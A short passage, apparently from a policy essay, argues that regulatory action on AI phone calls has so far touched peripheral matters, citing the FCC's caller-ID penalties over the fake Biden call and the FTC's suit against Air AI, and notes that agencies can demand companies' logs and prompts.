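Public enforcement has so far dealt with peripheral issues. The FCC's penalties over the fake Biden call concerned caller ID. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational sales agents, over promises it had allegedly made to its small-business customers, not over calls to consumers. An agency pursuing unlawful AI calls would have an advantage over the people who received them. The FTC, for example, can demand a company's logs and prompts before it files a complaint, so it does not need anyone to have noticed something odd about the voice.
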